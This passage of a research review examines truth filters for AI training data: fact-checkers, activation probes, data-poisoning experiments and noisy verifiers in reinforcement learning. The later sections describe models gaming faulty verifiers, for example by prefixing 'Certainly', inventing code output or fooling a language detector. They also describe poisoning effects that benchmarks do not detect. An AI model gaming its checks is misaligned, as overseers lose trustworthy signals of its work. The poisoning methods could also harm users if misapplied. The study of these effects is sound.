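| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
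| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The share of confirmed claims fell from 94% to 56%, but the share of refuted claims never rose above 2%. Nearly all of the decline went to the third verdict, because the checker didn't find enough evidence to decide. When it did find enough, it confirmed the claim at least 96% of the time at every distance.

The model may be less accurate on obscure subjects than on famous ones. An unverifiable claim can be true or invented, and Saeed and Razniewski warn that some of the subjects may not exist. But more searching could confirm many of these claims. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six undecided. Evidence from other websites confirmed five of those six.

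The same problem would affect a web filter, whose error rates would depend heavily on how it treats unverifiable claims. Suppose that a filter checks 100 claims from the last row of the table, that 10 of the 43 unverifiable ones are false, and that the checker's other verdicts are right. If the filter keeps the unverifiable claims, 10 of the 99 it accepts are false, so contamination is about 10%. If it drops them, it accepts no false claims but loses 33 of the 89 true ones. Those 33 are about subjects with little coverage elsewhere, so the next model may not learn them from other text.

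### Easy claims, hard claims and ordinary web text

AI systems judge claims most easily when the evidence is short and direct, when the claim is a well-known falsehood that someone has already debunked, or when the subject is widely covered. They have more trouble with long texts that contain a single wrong detail, answers to expert questions, rules that have changed, and claims on which good sources disagree. Claims about obscure subjects are also hard because the evidence is missing, and better judgment can't make up for that.

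A filter would need error rates for the mixture of claims found on the web, which none of the benchmarks samples. The claims in LLM-AggreFact come mostly from language models, and those in AVeriTeC were chosen by fact-checkers, who had a reason to doubt them. Chandra and colleagues tested TrueGL on 500 recent articles from news aggregators, but they report only the average error in its scores and don't say who rated each article's reliability.

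The base rates in these tests also differ from those of most web text. About 22% of the claims in LLM-AggreFact are unsupported, and roughly 60% of those in AVeriTeC are refuted. The rate for ordinary web pages is unknown and must vary widely by subject. When Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl, about 8% of the pages that took a side on a medical genetics question contradicted the right answer. The next table shows how much the base rate matters for a filter with GauntletScore's average error rates, if those rates held for truth as well as for support.

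| False claims in the text | Contamination after filtering | Share of removed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 82% |
| 22% | 7.3% | 45% |
| 60% | 29% | 14% |

On text where only one claim in twenty is false, about four out of five of the claims that this filter removes would be true. The filter's error rates would probably change too, because everyday mistakes on web pages differ from the errors of language models and from the rumours that fact-checkers choose. To measure the error rates on web text, researchers would have to draw claims at random from a crawl and have people investigate each one, including thousands of ordinary statements that nobody has had reason to doubt.

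## Whether a model's internal states reveal truth better than its answers

Having a model search the web and write a verdict on each claim costs too much for most of a crawl. A truth probe, like the one that filtered claims in the finetuning experiments, instead judges a claim from the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes a text. The model only has to read the claim once and doesn't write anything.

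A probe might also identify the true answer when the model gives a false one. Language models learn to imitate what people write, including their mistakes, and chat training rewards answers that users like, so a model could give a false answer even though its activations still separate it from the true one. But a probe uses no outside sources, so it is limited to what the model has already learned.

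### Building a probe

A developer starts with statements labelled true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran 1,116 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" through Llama 3.1 8B. At each of the model's 32 layers, they recorded the 4,096 activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. For one layer, call this list of numbers *h* and its average over the training sentences μ. The probe's estimate is

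*P*(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ)),

where *w* holds one weight for each activation and σ converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the estimates fit the labels. The resulting *w* is called a *truth direction*, because moving the activations along it raises the estimate. To judge a new claim, the developer runs the model on it, applies the formula and accepts the claim if the estimate is above a chosen cut-off.

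Early results were encouraging. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues found a truth direction in a model's internal states without any labels, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell used labelled statements to train small neural networks to detect truth from internal states, and Marks and Tegmark reported linear directions that worked on new subjects. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that some early probes failed on negated sentences. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Marks and Tegmark's explanation that such probes may have found features that only correlate with truth in the training data.

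The choice of layer accounts for some of these failures. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on positive sentences about cities, those from layers 4 to 10 ranked almost every negated sentence the wrong way round. Probes from the middle layers worked on both positive and negated sentences. Wording alone doesn't explain the better results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words of sentences about cities and tested it on negated sentences about Spanish translations. The classifier scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test.

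Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor filter. In *Social Priors* (2026), a probe built on Qwen3 32B had a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 finetuned versions of that model. When the cut-off was set to accept 1% of false statements, the probe typically accepted only half of the true ones. When it was set to accept 5% of false statements, the probe typically accepted 76% of the true ones. So *r* is 50% in the first case and 24% in the second. The test used short statements, which are much easier to judge than most web text.

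### Why a truth direction forms

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn to tell true statements from false ones without labels because each kind tends to appear near others of its kind in the training text. For example, a page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that infers whether a page is truthful can therefore predict the page's next words better.

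They tested this with a very small transformer. Each training example contained two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both were right, and otherwise random values replaced both. Once the model has seen the first fact, it can work out which kind of example it is reading. If there are very many possible values, this reduces its average error in predicting the second fact by

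*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, 0.47 bits when 90% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even when 99% of the examples were true, the transformer developed a truth direction. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and the direction then appeared abruptly after about 7,500 steps.

A linear probe on a transformer's activations detects whether the text agrees with the model's memory. The model retrieves the value it has memorised for a subject and compares it with the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel out, which leaves smaller activations than a mismatch does. The model then rescales its activations, which turns the difference in size into a direction that the probe can read.

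Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism, and large models may use others. Llama 3 8B does behave as the theory predicts. It assigned the correct word in a factual sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, pairs of events labelled as certainly false occurred about twice as often as chance would predict. But those labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, rather than errors in the article.

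In the small model, "truth" means the value that appears most often with a subject. The false values are random, so no single falsehood is common, but on the web many falsehoods are. In the earlier alloy example, the model memorises the 900°C that every page gives, so a page with that figure matches its memory and a page with the correct 950°C doesn't. The pages are otherwise accurate, so the surrounding text gives no hint of a mistake. By this mechanism, the probe should score 900°C as true and 950°C as false. It should do better on a falsehood like the flat Earth, which mostly appears among other false claims.

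### How well probes generalise

A web filter has to handle typos, slang and many languages. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements in ways that kept their meaning, for example by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. On simple, unaltered statements, their probes of Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. Scores fell as the wording became less like the model's training text. The researchers trained new probes on each altered set, so the drop reflects the model's activations and not just probes being tested on wording they weren't trained on.

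The decline varied a lot between models. On a scale where zero means no decline, Llama 3.1 70B scored −1.53 and Gemma 3 4B only −0.07. Asking the model whether a statement was true was no safer than using a probe. For Llama 3.1 8B, asking scored −0.64, while the two kinds of probe scored −0.43 and −0.46. A filter using either method would probably be less reliable on a hurried forum post than on an encyclopedia article making the same claim.

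Probes generalize better across kinds of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes of Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and also did well on the other four, including fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. This fits the idea that a probe measures whether a statement agrees with what the model has read, even if the statement doesn't describe anything real.

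The same probes almost completely failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to match what a user claimed to believe. In the other, the statements followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a general truth direction seems to exist, but a developer needs varied examples to find it. Chat training may make it harder to find. On answers changed to please a user, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter model before chat training and 0.62 after it.

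Probes are also weak on claims that require several steps. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on those longer lists reached 0.82. Both tasks rely on the same knowledge of where cities are, but the longer one requires counting. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Many web claims also take several steps to check, such as a claim that a city's crime rate has doubled since 2019. These experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

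Some poor results come from the way researchers train probes. If a model's correct answers tend to be shorter, a probe can learn to detect length instead of correctness. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, prevented this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was right. Each word followed half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so the probe couldn't rely on the answer's style or the added word alone. They trained only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on two other sets, including PopQA, which covers obscure subjects.

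| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

These AUROCs are for small neural networks, which beat every linear probe in five of the six tests on new question sets. All are above chance, so some of what a probe learns carries over. But they are far below the scores on simple true-or-false statements, and a filter that ranks only 57% of pairs correctly is close to useless. Servedio et al. (2025) had already warned that earlier probe results are hard to apply to text that models write themselves, because those results came from unrealistic artificial statements.

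### Comparing probes with answers

A probe can be much more accurate than the model's own answer when that answer is unreliable. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on a language model's activations to estimate economic statistics. A few dozen labelled examples were often enough to make these estimates more accurate than the figures the language model gave in text, especially for less common statistics.

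On general questions, the advantage of internal states seems to depend on how researchers use the model's output. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used a direction built from 50 labelled questions to choose between possible answers. On science and general exam questions, this beat the usual method, which picks the answer with the highest text probability under the model, by up to 32 percentage points. The usual method doesn't involve asking the model whether an answer is true, so the result doesn't show that a probe beats careful questioning. For classifying single answers as right or wrong, such a direction had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for text probability.

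The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. This matters because a filter most needs to catch popular myths. The direction identified the right answer 72 to 81% of the time, compared with 29 to 40% for text probability. The poor result for text probability isn't surprising, since a popular myth is probable text. The direction had to be built with labelled examples from TruthfulQA itself, because one built from science questions didn't work there. It may partly reflect differences in style between myths and their corrections, which wouldn't help with a myth written like a textbook.

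Two other studies found small gains from using activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to an error detector that already used the model's output. AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions and by less than 0.005 on another task, where the detector was already close to perfect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the question. The paper attributes this to correctness being "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". The main reason to use a probe is therefore that it takes little compute, since there is little evidence outside a few special cases that it reveals truth better than careful questioning of the model.

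### Whether a probe can correct a false belief

Probes detect a model's errors much better when the model is guessing than when it has learned a misleading association. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give an example of each. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model may also give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because his name and that city often appear together. To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the model from using the subject's name when it predicted the answer. If this changed the prediction a lot, they counted the error as a learned association.

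On Llama 3 8B, the best probe of the model's activations separated correct answers from guesses with an AUROC of 0.93, but it separated correct answers from association errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. On a Mistral model, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The activations mainly reflected whether the model was recalling something it had learned, which it does both when it answers correctly and when it makes a false association. Association errors were also more common for famous subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most viewed Wikipedia subjects and 1% of answers about the least viewed. A probe would therefore be weakest on errors about the subjects people write about most.

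Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on general-knowledge questions, then applied them to models that had trained on thousands of documents asserting a false fact. Except for the most absurd facts, the probes usually classified the new falsehood as true and the fact it had replaced as false. The models in *Social Priors* trained on text describing different versions of the world, and the frozen probe's scores also depended on which version a model had learned. In all 12 cases that allowed a test, negating claims from a model's own version lowered their truth scores, while negating claims from the other versions raised them.

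Slocum and colleagues then made it as easy as they could for a probe to find the planted falsehoods. They gave one model 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same way, and trained probes on labelled statements about these and 20 ordinary topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five other believable ones, which were about earlier events. Even the successes may not mean that the model had doubts, because the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference.

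A probe can therefore correct a model's answer when the activations still separate true claims from false ones. But if the model has learned a falsehood as fact, an ordinary truth probe classifies it as true. Training the probe on better labels helps only if the activations still contain some trace of the difference, and someone must first find out independently which claims are false. A developer could still use a probe as a first check that takes little compute, to find claims the model has learned little about and search for evidence on those. This check would miss falsehoods that the model recalls as readily as facts.

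## How much false text changes what a model says

Every kind of filter described so far lets some false claims through. The accuracy a filter needs therefore depends on how much false text a training set can contain before the new model starts to repeat it.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to pass on medical errors than models trained on the original. *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, by Tangermann, quotes the researchers as reporting that one million tokens of vaccine misinformation among 100 billion led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. This is a modest effect, much smaller than Tangermann's headline suggests when it describes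 the whole model as compromised.

More worryingly, the altered models did as well as the clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers use to evaluate medical language models, probably because few of the questions were about the planted claims. Alber and colleagues did catch 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the models' output with a database of known medical relationships. The combined score they report implies that about a fifth of what this check flagged was harmless.

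### A tiny share of all text can be half of one topic

A model learns about vaccines mainly from text about vaccines, so the other 99.999% of the dataset does little to correct a falsehood about them. If a falsehood makes up a share ε of all training text, and true text on the same question makes up a share *t*, the false share of the text on that question is

ε / (ε + *t*).

With ε at 0.001%, as in the medical experiment, the result depends on how much true text there is:

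| True text on the question, as a share of all text | False share on the question |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 91% |

The planted articles were probably a minority of the text about vaccines in The Pile, because people write a lot about vaccines. On a narrower question, such as a rare side effect of one vaccine, the same number of articles could easily be the majority.

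Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) also found effects at this scale in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models from scratch on web text with traces of text slanted towards one of two rival companies or brands. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that side than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. The last column shows the increase that remained after further training on clean chat and safety examples.

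| Parameters | 0.001% slanted | 0.01% slanted | 0.1% slanted | 0.1%, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Cutting the slanted text to a hundredth of its original amount removed less than half of its effect on the largest model. Size alone may not explain why the larger models shifted more at the lowest share, because they also trained on more text. At 0.001%, the smallest model trained on about 26,000 slanted tokens and the largest on about 520,000. The number of times a claim appears in the training text may matter as well as its share of that text.

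The drop after chat training is encouraging, especially because it was greatest in the larger models. But the test measured a preference between two brands, and a false statement of fact might last longer.

### Varying the share of false versions

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) varied how much of the text on each question was false. The researchers took Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text, and trained them further on text about 52 well-known subjects. Each fact had a true version and a believable false one, such as hockey players hitting a ball rather than a puck. The text repeated these versions in several styles, from news reports to forum posts.

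| False share of the training text | Questions answered with the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, at most about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but at 50% the models probably still gave the true answer more often than the false one. At every level, typically 25 to 35% of the answers matched neither version, so the false text replaced right answers rather than only making the models less certain. Assuming that 30% of answers matched neither version, the false version accounts for roughly 10%, 43% and 86% of the rest, which is not far from its share of the training text.

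The change carried over to questions in other formats, and models trained briefly on false text wrote coherent explanations for their wrong answers. The models also got fewer questions right when asked in Russian, but they gave unclear answers more often than the planted one. Scores fell sharply on a test of common sense but barely changed on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The 7-billion-parameter models also got better at formal logic, which is hard to explain and is a reason to be careful about reading much into the side effects.

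These models already knew the true answers, so they may have been harder to mislead than a new model would be. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed one false rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models showed no preference for the truth, even at 3 billion parameters. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, the model preferred it in 90%.

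Random errors did less harm. When each incorrect solution contained its own random error, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, although correct solutions made up half of the training text. When incorrect solutions outnumbered correct ones four to one, the correct solution still got 36%, compared with its 20% share of the text. One false rule that changed only a single step also did slightly worse than the correct rule, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why. Otherwise, a false version did best when its copies agreed with one another, as copies of a rumour do.

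### Damage that a direct question misses

After training on false text, a model can answer a direct question correctly and still use the fact wrongly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on text that gave some countries the wrong capital, and trained matched models on true statements. They then ran a game in which a simple program is given eight cities and has to identify a country's capital from a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The program picks the city that best fits the answers, so one wrong answer can't change the result.

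After the heaviest training on false text, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests. But the program using them picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthful models. A direct test can therefore overestimate how much a falsehood will affect later decisions.

A test that records only which capital a model prefers can also miss damage from false text. With half as many false statements, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (one case is one country in one training run). Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model's answers changed the pick from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 such games with the larger model. Between two truthfully trained versions, the pick changed this way in the same cases in only three games for the smaller model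 and one or two for the larger. False training had almost erased the smaller model's preference for the true capital but had not reversed it, so the test did not detect the change.

These were extreme amounts, with false statements making up 21 to 35% of the training tokens. A second experiment used a real rumour and much less false text. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on text in which such posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires included claims of arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

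Only 7 of those 15 answers included the figure 183. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, passages that mentioned arson arrests produced the false story in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages with the number 183 and the correct legal wording never produced it. A filter that checked only the number could therefore accept passages whose wording leads a model to repeat the false story.

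Later training on true statements doesn't always repair the damage. In one set of runs, where false statements had replaced the true ones, corrected Qwen models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests, but the program picked it in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. The program picked it in 88.4% of games when the models had trained only on true statements before the same correction, and in 82.7% when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. Most web topics probably resemble this last case, since somebody has usually written down the true version too.

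### Why contamination has to be counted by topic

Suppose a filter accepts a billion claims, 10,000 on each of 100,000 topics, and 0.1% of them are false. If the false claims are spread evenly, each topic has 10 of them, which would hardly affect a model. But if they are concentrated in about 170 topics, 60% of the claims on each of those topics are false. On Krestnikov's figures, a new model would then mostly prefer the false version on those topics. Contamination is 0.1% in both cases, and a benchmark that didn't cover the 170 topics would not show the difference.

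A filter therefore has to control the false share of the accepted text on each question. That share is already low on many settled subjects. Mohri and colleagues, for example, found about 8% for medical genetics. At a false share of 10%, the models in *Layer of Truth* gave the false version less than a tenth of the time. A filter matters most where at least as many pages state a falsehood as state the truth.

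Counting by topic can still miss effects on other topics. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, finetuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. As the maths answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The effect was strongest when the model's internal states still favoured the true answer after training. Safety filters wouldn't have stopped this kind of text. In a related test with single false facts, the classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset.

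This effect is probably weaker for text that a truth filter has accepted. A new model starts with no knowledge for the text to contradict, and the claims that get through tend to be believable. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found less misalignment when they presented a false fact as part of a coherent story that the model came to accept. But they finetuned a finished model, so their results don't establish what happens in pretraining.

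None of these experiments measures how a very large model, trained from scratch on web text, responds as the share of false text about a single question changes. Krestnikov's largest models learned only maths, and the largest model from Graf and colleagues had 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models could be more vulnerable or less. They memorise rare statements more easily, so a few false pages could be enough to mislead them where no other page covers the question. But they may also be better at working out from the rest of a page whether to trust it.

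### Whether a model needs to see falsehoods to recognise them

Removing false text could also make later filters less accurate. In a self-training loop, the new model becomes the next filter, and it might be worse at detecting falsehoods if it was never trained on any.

Filtering out toxic text has a similar effect. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that it made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. As 4chan's share rose from 0% to 25%, the models got steadily better at detecting toxicity. They also wrote more toxic text, but this toxicity became easier to suppress by adjusting the models' activations.

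Toxicity is an imperfect guide to falsehood, though, because a model can often recognise an insult from its wording but can't recognise a wrong date that way. To detect the error, it mostly needs to have learned the right date, which it can do from true text.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models only on correct solutions to artificial school maths problems. After a little finetuning, these models detected errors in their own solution steps with more than 99% accuracy. Correcting the errors was harder. Models solved problems better if their pretraining text included wrong steps followed immediately by corrections, even when about half of the steps had an error inserted. Adding such text later, through light finetuning, didn't significantly help.

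If Ravfogel and colleagues are right about why truth directions form, nothing would cause a model trained only on true pages to develop one. But their small model developed one when only 1% of its training examples were false, and a real filter will usually let some false text through.

Training on falsehoods can also teach a model how to respond to them. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) finetuned two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the requested action. Control models received the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. When asked to rate a message's credibility first, the models trained on false notices carried out harmful requests from real scams and false claims less often than the controls did. The protection was weaker without the rating step, and the training sometimes made the models worse at legitimate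 tasks. The experiment measured the models' actions, which can differ a lot from their judgements of credibility. Without any defence, the five models in the main study acted on 27 to 99% of the false notices they had themselves rated untrustworthy.

The useful examples in both the maths and the notice experiments paired the error with a correction or a refusal, so these experiments don't support leaving falsehoods in the text on their own. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) similarly proposes finetuning on a small number of false claims, each marked as false and paired with the correct information. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of false documents and found that a warning alone may not be enough.

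The web already contains many suitable examples of false claims paired with corrections, because an article that debunks a rumour normally repeats it first. A filter that judges each sentence separately could delete the rumour and leave a correction that no longer makes sense. To keep such articles intact, the filter has to distinguish the claims a page makes from those it only reports.

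## How a filter's errors behave when the model trains on what it accepts

The experiments on false text mostly covered a single round of training. In a self-training loop, a filter's errors can shrink, persist or grow over successive rounds. Nobody appears to have run such a loop on web text with a filter that judges truth. The best experiments use verifiers that score a model's own answers to maths or programming problems, where researchers can check whether each verdict is right.

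Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Some of the results won't carry over to web text. A model can change its answers to suit the verifier, while web pages stay as their authors wrote them. Training with a verifier also pushes the model away from rejected answers, whereas a filter only leaves rejected claims out. Right verdicts on some arithmetic problems can make up for wrong verdicts on others because the skill carries over between problems, but learning the melting point of one alloy doesn't correct a false belief about another.

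Two findings should also apply to web text. Nothing in the training loop flags the errors a verifier accepts, and the pattern of those errors matters as well as their number. But the evidence is narrow. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Why random errors weaken the signal

A short calculation gives the effect of random errors. Suppose a share *p* of the model's answers to a problem are wrong. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − *r* and a wrong one earns *a*, so the average over all answers is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) + *pa*. Measured from that average,

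a correct answer earns +*p* · *J*, and a wrong answer earns −(1 − *p*) · *J*,

where *J* = 1 − *a* − *r* is Youden's *J*. The gap between them is exactly *J*. If half of the answers are wrong, a perfect verifier puts correct answers 0.5 above the average. A verifier with both error rates at 10% puts them 0.4 above it, and one with both at 40% puts them only 0.1 above it. When *J* is zero, the rewards don't favour either kind of answer, and when it is negative they favour the wrong ones.

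Rad and colleagues derive a similar result for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that also divides these relative rewards by their standard deviation σ. In the simplest case, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the size of the training steps. As long as *J* is above zero, *p* falls towards zero, and a smaller *J* makes the fall slower. At *J* = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Progress is also slow when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If the model never writes a right answer, *p* stays at 1, because the verifier has nothing to reward.

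To test this, they trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt before training. These are the averages over five runs:

| *J* | Wrong answers accepted (*a*) | Right answers rejected (*r*) | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
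| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order, and the model almost stopped solving problems when *J* was only slightly negative. The runs ended after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the models with noisy verifiers would eventually have caught up.

With the two verifiers that had a *J* of 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. This may be because the formula divides by σ. About 87% of the answers were wrong at the start, so the verifier that accepts no wrong answers gives few rewards, which makes σ small. Dividing by this small σ makes the signal more than twice as strong as it is with the verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers.

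The equation assumes that training includes no penalty for moving too far from the original model. Developers often add one, and Rad and colleagues find that noise then affects where training ends as well as how long it takes. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, and found that random errors led to losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Other features of the set-up may have caused part of those losses.

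#### How a model can improve with 40% of verdicts reversed

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a model can still learn when the verifier makes many random errors. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems and reversed the verifier's verdicts on a random share of them, so that on those problems only wrong answers earned a reward. The model initially scored about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score peaked at 75.9% with no verdicts reversed and at 72.0% with verdicts reversed on 40% of the problems, a reversal rate that gives a *J* of only 0.2. Training failed when they reversed the verdicts on half of the problems, which makes *J* zero.

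This result doesn't mean that a truth filter could be wrong 40% of the time and still be safe to train on. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to". The model still reached 70.2% before its answers became so long that its score fell. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model had already gained in pretraining, so most of the improvement didn't depend on correct verdicts.

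A filter for pretraining text selects the claims a model learns from. If the filter accepted false claims and rejected true ones on 40% of topics, the model would read only false claims on those topics.

Some models also tolerate much more noise than others. Gupta and Joshi note that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed in the same experiments when 30% of the problems were reversed. *J* was 0.4, so Rad's equation predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the weakness to Llama's poorer reasoning ability.

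A model can also improve when its rewards carry no information about correctness. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *J* therefore describes the verifier's contribution to training, which can matter less than what the model learned beforehand.

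### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The *J* result also assumes that the error rates stay fixed. Egashira and colleagues tested verifiers whose errors depended on how the model wrote its answer. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so the researchers could train on a faulty verifier's verdicts while tracking the model's true accuracy.

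A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo model with 7 billion were trained for 500 steps, with four answers to each problem. Before training, 20.6% of the Qwen model's answers and 16.2% of the OLMo model's were right. Each verifier was perfect except for one planted fault. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved after training.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen 1.7B | OLMo 7B |
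|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

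False rejections tied to a format did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to fool the language detector.

Systematic false acceptances did far more damage. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" got a reward for every answer, right or wrong. Because the rewards were all equal, training no longer favored right answers, and the model stopped improving. It still did most sums correctly, since the word didn't interfere with the arithmetic. The "python" rule led to collapse because the model replaced the arithmetic with invented code output.

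The researchers saw the same patterns when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds, and also in an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters.

#### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

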